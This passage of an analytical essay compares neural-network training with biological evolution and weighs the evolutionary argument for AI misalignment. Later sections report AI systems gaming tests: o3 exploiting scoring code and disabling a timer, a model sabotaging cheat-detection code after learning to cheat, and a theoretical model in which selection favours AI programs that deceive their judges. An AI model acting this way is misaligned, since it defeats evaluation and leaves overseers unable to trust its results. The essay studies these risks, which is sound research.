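3. Keep the mutation if the loss has not risen. If the loss has risen by ΔL, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔL), and otherwise restore the old parameters.

A mutation that raises the loss is slightly less likely to survive than one that lowers it. When mutations are small, the average change per step is −βσ²/2 times the gradient, so the procedure amounts to gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise with variance σ². If the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average change is still directly downhill, but its size no longer depends on the slope's steepness.

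The team tested this on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed gradient descent in a network with 90 parameters, as did the average of 100 runs in a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. In a test that sometimes accepted harmful mutations, the average of the runs resembled gradient descent, although individual runs looked little like it.

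The match is exact only for infinitely small mutations, and it fails when a typical mutation changes the loss too much. Averaging also makes sense only while the runs stay close together. If half of them settled in one valley of the loss and half in another, the average network might have a higher loss than the networks in either valley.

Whitelam and colleagues' procedure most resembles a population in which mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arises. Their proof assumes that mutations have small effects, but changing a single letter of DNA can kill an organism. The proof also doesn't cover populations whose members exchange genetic material. It shows that selection can follow a gradient without anything calculating it, but not that biological evolution usually does.

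### Does training minimise the loss?

If Whitelam and colleagues' procedure runs for long enough, the chance of finding the network at any particular setting of its parameters is proportional to

exp(−L/T)

where L is the loss and T, the temperature, is 1/β. This has the same form as the formula behind free fitness, with low temperature in place of large population size. As with forms that many genotypes produce, a region that contains many settings can therefore be more likely as a whole than one with a lower loss.

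Suppose the loss has two valleys, or basins, one lower by 0.01 and the other 1,000 times larger. They are equally likely when e^(0.01/T) = 1,000, so T = 0.01/ln 1,000, or about 0.0014.

| Temperature | Time in the lower basin | Time in the larger basin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 96% | 4% |
| 0.0014 | about half | about half |
| 0.0020 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.0050 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

A 1,000-fold difference in volume between basins is small for a neural network. A basin that is 1 per cent wider than another in each of 700 directions has about 1,000 times the volume, and modern networks have millions or billions of parameters.

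Stochastic gradient descent would have this long-run distribution if its noise were equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the parameters. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, explain that the temperature would then be proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Momentum raises the temperature, by a factor of ten at a typical value of 0.9.

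But real training noise depends on the parameters. In the case with correct values of 2 and 4, the two training examples pull θ in opposite directions at the minimum. If both values were 3, both pulls would be zero there and θ would stop moving. Noise also tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, so no single temperature describes it.

Uneven noise can change the outcome even when the loss is the same everywhere. Suppose a flat, enclosed region of parameter space has twice as much noise variance in one half as in the other. The parameters leave the noisier half more quickly and spend only a third of their time there, whereas the formula with a single temperature predicts equal time in each half. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind in a simple type of network. When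 the training data contained no errors, the network's main component ended at exactly the right value under ordinary training, but remained spread out when the researchers substituted noise of equal strength in all directions.

Even at very low learning rates, stochastic gradient descent may not favour the setting with the lowest loss. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) proved in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* that the long-run distribution still resembles exp(−E/η), where η is the learning rate, but the "energy" E depends on the noise as well as the loss. The algorithm spends nearly all its time near the minimum with the lowest energy, which can differ from the one with the lowest loss. In the special case of even, bell-shaped noise, E is the loss times a constant, so the two minima are the same.

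*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes the looser rule that training at a fixed learning rate minimises the loss minus temperature times entropy. Entropy here measures how widely the parameters spread, and the temperature can be any quantity that rises with the learning rate. According to *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025), the researchers chose the temperature that best fitted the rule. This makes the rule easier to satisfy than if they had fixed the temperature in advance.

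These results describe where training would end up if it continued indefinitely with the same settings. At low learning rates, the time it takes to move between basins can grow exponentially as the rate falls. Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training and then stop, so the final network may depend heavily on where it started. Training reliably lowers the loss, often by a great deal, but neither theory nor practice implies that it finds the lowest possible loss.

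### A preference for simple functions

Large networks often make no errors on their training examples. Many different networks can fit the same examples, so the objective does little to determine which one training produces. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) argue in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that it is usually one that computes a simple function.

Researchers trained networks on functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer, which gives 128 possible input combinations. A network that learns the right answers for 64 of them could still give any set of answers for the other 64, so about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples. Choosing among these functions at random would do no better than chance on the remaining input combinations, but the trained networks did much better when the target function was simple.

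To find out why, the team gave networks random parameters 100 million times and recorded which functions they computed. A function's probability fell exponentially with its complexity, as happens with the forms that random genomes produce. Each extra unit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions but, in an ordinary network, roughly halves the probability of each one. Simple functions are therefore about as likely in total as the far more numerous complex ones.

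Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias in one kind of network by starting it with larger random parameters. The altered networks still learned the training examples perfectly, but they made many more mistakes on new inputs than the original networks when the target was simple. Both did badly when the target was very complex. Larger starting parameters might also have changed how training proceeded, but the team's predictions from random sampling alone, without simulating training, matched the main trends.

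An earlier study compared training with random sampling in many networks and data sets. Stochastic gradient descent was about as likely to find a given function as random parameters were to produce it, counting only parameters that fit the training examples. If this holds generally, the bias towards simple functions comes mostly from how parameters map to functions, just as a bias in the genotype–phenotype map can make some forms common without selection for them.

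Huang and Deng describe evidence that training noise also pushes networks out of narrow basins and into broad ones, which resembles "survival of the flattest" in evolution. But the breadth of a basin is hard to define. In many networks, one can double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it without changing what the network computes. This alters how sharply the loss curves, so the same function can appear to lie in a narrow basin or a broad one. Huang and Deng also warn that the bias toward flatter or simpler solutions depends on the model.

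A simple function is not always the right one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) cites research on the pitfalls of this bias and on networks that learn shortcuts. One of these studies found that image classifiers relied too much on texture and became more accurate when made to rely more on shape. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that their theory explains why large networks generalise at all, rather than why one good network does better than another. Their case is strong for small networks, but it is less certain how much of the largest models' behaviour it explains, because nobody can count the functions such a model could compute.

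### How training differs from evolution

Nobody writes down a fitness function for wild organisms, and their fitness can change as the population changes, which is how selection lowered average fitness in the prisoner's dilemma. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on the parameters and a fixed set of examples, so exact gradient descent with small enough steps can't raise it. Training a program against copies of itself is closer to evolution in this respect, because each improvement makes the opponent harder to beat.

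Calculating the gradient also saves a great deal of trial and error. Suppose we compare a small gradient step with a random mutation of the same length, keeping the mutation only if it lowers the loss. By Whitelam and colleagues' formula, the gradient step lowers the loss √(2πN) times as much on average in a network with N parameters. That is about 217 times as much for their network of 7,489 parameters, and about 80,000 times as much for a network of a billion. Calculating the gradient takes only a few times as long as calculating the loss.

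A population can respond to selection only if its members differ, and selection tends to reduce those differences. Gradient descent keeps just one set of parameters and can change any of them at any step. It therefore has nothing like the sickle-cell equilibrium, where two alleles persist because people with one copy of each do best.

Gradient descent has no recombination, so it does not break up successful combinations of parameters the way sex breaks up combinations of genes. Parameters also do not reproduce, so one parameter cannot spread at the expense of the rest the way the t-haplotype does in mice.

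Some learning algorithms are more like evolution. Otwinowski and LaMont designed one that keeps a population of candidate solutions and blends them to make new ones. When there are many parameters, random mutations rarely point in useful directions, but blends vary in the directions in which good solutions already differ. They left out randomness in reproduction because it would eliminate good candidates by chance, just as drift eliminates most beneficial mutations.

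### Several stages, several objectives

Developers train today's large language models in stages, each with its own objective. In the first, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next, so the loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for each answer it produces and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. The reward may come from another model trained on people's preferences, or from an automatic check that a calculation or program is correct.

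The stages of training can favour different answers to the same question. A common mistake may be a good prediction of the next words in a document but receive no reward in the last stage. A model at the end of training therefore need not have the lowest possible loss on the first objective.

Even the last stage may not aim purely at reward. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that the previous stage produced. In the usual version, the penalty is a weight λ times the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. The best possible model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

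q × e^(r/λ)

where q is the answer's old probability and r is its reward. Suppose the old model gave answer A 1,000 times as often as answer B, but B earns one more point. The new model should give them equally often when λ = 1/ln 1,000, or about 0.14, and should still prefer A if λ is larger. In that case a model that perfectly optimised the stage's full objective would more often give the answer with the lower reward.

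## What evolution can tell us about the goals of trained AI systems

Writers on AI safety often treat human evolution as a warning about training. Their argument has three premises:

1. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness, even now that they can understand it.
3. Training an AI system resembles evolution in the respects that matter.

Some writers compare AI training to evolution and conclude that a system trained on some objective may not pursue it. One real example of an optimising process that produced minds with other goals is enough to support "may not". Some of these writers argue for the stronger conclusion that a capable system probably won't pursue its objective and that the result would be disastrous. That conclusion depends much more on how closely training resembles evolution.

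### From a possibility to a prediction

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the usual terms for this argument in 2019. They used "mesa-optimiser" for a learned system that searches for ways to achieve some goal, and gave humans, produced by evolution, as an example. Two systems can do equally well in training even if one pursues the training objective and the other pursues something that merely accompanied it. They presented the second kind of system as a risk and asked which conditions would make it more likely.

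In 2022, Nate Soares predicted that an AI system's abilities would at some point spread quickly to many new areas, while the good behaviour it had shown in training would not. He called this the "sharp left turn", and human evolution was his main example. Humans, unlike apes, can reason about fitness, but they still eat and have sex for other reasons. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a powerful AI built with present methods would have strange goals that nobody chose. They compare these to human appetites, which led people to invent sweeteners with no food value.

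### Did evolution optimise humans for fitness?

The first premise, that evolution maximises fitness, is imprecise biology. Selection can lower a population's average fitness, and individuals behave as if they maximised their own fitness only under certain conditions. Some critics add that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the target of selection.

Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, and 60 per cent of their colour alleles are pale. She breeds from every moth with two pale alleles, three quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. In the next generation 67.5 per cent of the alleles are pale, so the pale allele's fitness was about 1.4 times the dark one's. That ratio describes how strongly she favours pale moths, but it would be odd to say she was trying to raise their fitness. The calculation is the same if birds do the choosing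 instead.

The favoured trait can also change. Some bacteria make a poison together with an antidote. While they are rare, the poison kills their competitors, and this benefit outweighs the energy needed to make it. Once all the survivors are immune, bacteria that stop making the poison save energy and spread. Later, those that stop making the antidote spread too, and the poison becomes useful again. On this view, evolution selected our ancestors for many things at different times, including hunger, sexual jealousy and care for children. Most people still have these drives, so human history looks more like a success for selection than a failure. A developer who always rewarded the same thing might be even more successful at instilling it.

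The objection improves the wording of the first premise, but most of the argument still holds. We can also describe training as a process that strengthens whatever traits happened to earn reward. The trained system has those traits, but it need not have the training objective as a goal. The question is still whether the traits will produce what the developers wanted when conditions change. In humans, care for children still serves its original function fairly well in modern conditions, but a taste for sugar does not.

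### Are humans a success by evolution's measure?

Jacob Cannell accepts that most people don't consciously pursue fitness but argues that this doesn't matter. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he finds that there are more than 10,000 times as many humans as members of a typical great ape species. He argues that if evolution has a measure of success, humans are near the top of it. He also points out that if intelligence often made species stop breeding, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations built by other animals.

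A commenter replies that selection within a population increases an allele's share, not the total number of copies. An allele can therefore spread through the whole population while leaving everyone with fewer offspring, like defection in the prisoner's dilemma. An allele that gave everyone more offspring but reduced its own share would disappear, even though it helped the species. Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species. That is true, but the commenter is probably right that most selection has happened within populations.

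Cannell is right that a mind can have different goals from those its designer intended and still produce results that score well on the designer's measure. His evidence that this is likely is weaker, because the missing ruins show only that no other known species reached the same stage. That leaves one unfinished case. He also says that if people stopped having enough children, genes for consciously wanting descendants would become more common. This safeguard needs many competing individuals and many generations, so it would offer little protection against one powerful system with the wrong goal.

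### Is training more like evolution or like growing up?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) rejects the third premise. Evolution acts on genes, but genes build brains that then learn for decades. If a brain makes two updates per second, which Pope considers conservative, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once.

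In most animals, what an individual has learned disappears when it dies. Humans began to pass some of it on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn is passed on, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. This would explain the sudden rise in human abilities without assuming a general rule that abilities outrun goals. AI developers already put most of their computing power into single large training runs, so they aren't discarding learning on a comparable scale and can't get a similar jump by starting to keep it.

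Pope argues that the difference between people on the savannah and people in a modern city doesn't show what happens to a trained system's goals when it meets new conditions, because the city dweller's brain learned in the city. In machine learning terms, the two people are separate training runs. Pope thinks learning within one lifetime, guided by the brain's own reward signals, is a better comparison, though he doesn't consider even that very informative.

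This is a strong objection to most uses of the evolutionary example, but it doesn't cover every case. When the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, many of the women who took it had grown up without it. They kept the goals they had learned and pursued them by a new method. Their behaviour supports Pope's view that learned goals can survive a change in conditions. It also supports the second premise, since fitness was not one of those goals.

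In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope clarified that he objects to using the human leap in ability as evidence for a similar leap in AI. He also objects to still using evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees that human evolution is not a great analogy but tries to offer a better one. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes his version, in which an intelligent designer called Ev sets up humanity's starting conditions and then goes away for 100,000 years. Byrnes finds both reassurance and concern in this comparison, but ends up mostly pessimistic. If Ev had checked on people every week, she could have corrected their goals as they learned. The comparison is therefore most worrying for systems that learn and act for long periods without supervision, and much less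 so for a model that its developers can test and retrain at any point.

Those who doubt the analogy can also point to ordinary experience. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist complains that the pessimist won't accept "We train for X and get X" as a step in a plan. People train networks to do very specific tasks all the time, and the networks do them. The networks' success is good evidence about behaviour in conditions like those in training, but weaker evidence about behaviour in new conditions, because many different functions can fit the same training examples.

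### Goals that selection may never have favoured

The argument from evolution usually treats any gap between human goals and fitness as a failure of optimisation. Drift and self-organisation suggest that selection may instead have had little to do with some of those goals. None of the writers above makes this argument, which applies the earlier findings about biology to their debate.

For most of human ancestry, drift largely decided the fate of alleles with very small effects on reproduction. If some alleles slightly strengthen a liking for music or solitude, they may have become common by luck. Selection may also have preserved the brain without ever favouring some of the tastes it produces. Those tastes may be by-products of the way brains grow and learn, as the spandrels of St Mark's were by-products of its arches.

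The same reasoning applies to humans' lack of inclusive fitness as a goal. Mutation may never have produced an ancestor whose brain represented inclusive fitness and planned for it. If so, the absence of such a brain shows that it was hard for mutation to produce, not that selection for fitness tends to produce minds with other goals.

Genetic drift and self-organisation only partly weaken the argument. Its main examples are hunger and sexual desire, which affect reproduction so strongly that selection almost certainly shaped them. Training is also subject to influences other than its objective, since it is noisy and biased towards simple functions, so a trained system may acquire goals that the objective never favoured. In that case, developers could learn even less about the system's goals by studying the objective.

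### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

Alex Turner has argued that "reward is not the optimization target" of a system trained by reinforcement learning. He starts from what reward does in the simplest algorithms. After the system takes an action, the algorithm changes each parameter θ by

Δθ = α × R × (slope of ln π)

where π is the probability that the system gave to the action, R is the reward that followed, and α is the learning rate. Suppose that a cleaning robot is equally likely to put rubbish in a bin or leave it, and that θ is the logarithm of the odds of binning it. The slope is then 0.5. With α = 0.1, a reward of 1 raises the chance of binning from 50 to about 51 per cent, and a reward of 10 raises it to about 62 per cent.

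Reward determines how much the algorithm strengthens what the robot just did. The formula does not require the robot to have any idea of reward. If the robot has never pressed the button that delivers the reward, the algorithm has never strengthened button-pressing. Turner adds that a robot that cared about clean floors would have a reason not to press the button, because pressing it might change what the robot cared about.

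He also argues from evolution that selection for reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, because selection for fitness did not produce creatures that pursue fitness. He agrees with the standard argument on this point but draws a different lesson, that developers should think about which habits each reward strengthens and worry less about finding an objective that would be safe to maximise.

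Turner limits the thesis to methods in which the algorithm doesn't plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that the thesis fails even for these methods, because a network can learn to learn. Suppose a network with memory plays thousands of short games, each with two slot machines, and the better-paying machine varies from game to game. The best strategy is to try both machines and then stay with the one that pays more. A network that has learned this strategy looks for reward in a game it has never seen, even though the training algorithm only strengthened its past actions.

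Language models pose another difficulty because they learn about rewards and training from text before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore have thoughts about reward from the start, and reinforcement learning may strengthen those thoughts if they lead to high scores. Turner has since acknowledged this and says the question is now empirical.

### Experiments on cheating

The simplest experiments separate the reward from something that usually accompanies it. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. It had learned the goal of reaching the corner, which earned the same reward as finding the cheese throughout training.

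Large language models sometimes behave more as though they wanted the score itself. In June 2025 METR, which tests AI models, reported on o3, a model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning. o3 exploited the scoring system in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 per cent) at a larger set of tasks. METR suggested that the difference arose because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one case, when it was supposed to write a faster program, o3 found the answer that the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the method for measuring time. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times.

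The results show that o3 knew what people wanted and sometimes went for the score anyway, but not that it pursued reward as a goal. METR was testing the model, not training it, so cheating brought no reward that could have changed its parameters. The model may have been repeating a habit that training had reinforced, just as fig wasps start again with mostly sons when they enter a second fig, but a model that wanted high scores for their own sake would have behaved the same way.

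In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, published an experiment that gives more evidence about goals. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. In 12 per cent of attempts at one test, it tried to sabotage code for detecting cheating.

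The team then repeated the training, this time telling the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The two versions earned reward for the same kind of cheating but developed different dispositions, so the reward alone didn't determine what they learned. This supports the weak conclusion of the standard argument, and Turner's claim that reward is not automatically the goal. The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary training, though, because the researchers had taught the model how to cheat beforehand.

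### Evolution among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks claimed in 2023 that AI systems will themselves evolve by natural selection, because they vary, developers copy features of successful systems into new ones, and some systems spread more widely than others. He argued that competition between companies and between armies would favour systems that deceive people, gain power and are hard to switch off. This argument concerns which systems become common, and it would apply even if each system faithfully pursued its training objective.

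Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 that domestication is the better comparison. Farmers selected cattle and dogs for docility, and foresighted developers can likewise select AI systems for obedience and lack of aggression. Such selection need not favour selfishness, even in a competitive market. They agree with Hendrycks that systems which "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be very dangerous. Their reply is convincing as long as people select for the traits they really want, but domestication has often produced traits that breeders didn't intend, such as the breathing problems of flat-faced dogs.

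*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models how selection would act if AI programs designed their own successors. Each program proposes new programs with certain probabilities. People decide what share of computing power each program's descendants receive, and this share is the program's fitness. In this model each program leads only to new ones, so lineages branch and never rejoin, whereas biological mutations are small and roughly reversible.

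Fitness does not always rise. If every program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever, because there are no competing variants to select from. A program's long-run success depends on the average growth of its whole line of descent, which Harris calls its lineage exponent. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have 1.5, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 2. After five generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 15.2 and B's by a factor of 16, and B's lead keeps increasing after that.

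Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and produces only copies of itself. Suppose that η is 0.1 and the upper limit is 2. At least a tenth of the offspring of unlocked programs are then locked, so the number of unlocked programs can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 in each generation. The number of locked copies of the best programs grows by a factor of nearly 2, so they eventually make up almost the whole population.

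The locked copies protect past improvements from bad redesigns. Average fitness can swing up and down forever under the weaker condition that each program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself. If fitness has no upper limit, large numbers of poor programs can keep appearing even with locking.

The model also leaves out drift, because it tracks only proportions and treats the population as infinitely large. In a real population of a few dozen systems, the best locked copy could disappear by chance before it had spread, as most beneficial mutations do.

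Programs with high fitness are not necessarily useful to people. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, the expected result could be disastrous even when nearly all programs were close to maximum fitness. Harris also considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its success at deceiving the people who judge it. If ability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, only programs with both at their maximum reach 13. Under the locking conditions, the population approaches this maximum, so selection increases deception as well as ability.

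This result assumes that the two parts are inherited independently and add up. If judges often caught deceptive programs and cut off their computing power, the fittest program might be an honest one. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the advantage of deceiving judges. But programs could still exploit the tests, as o3 did with automatic scoring systems.
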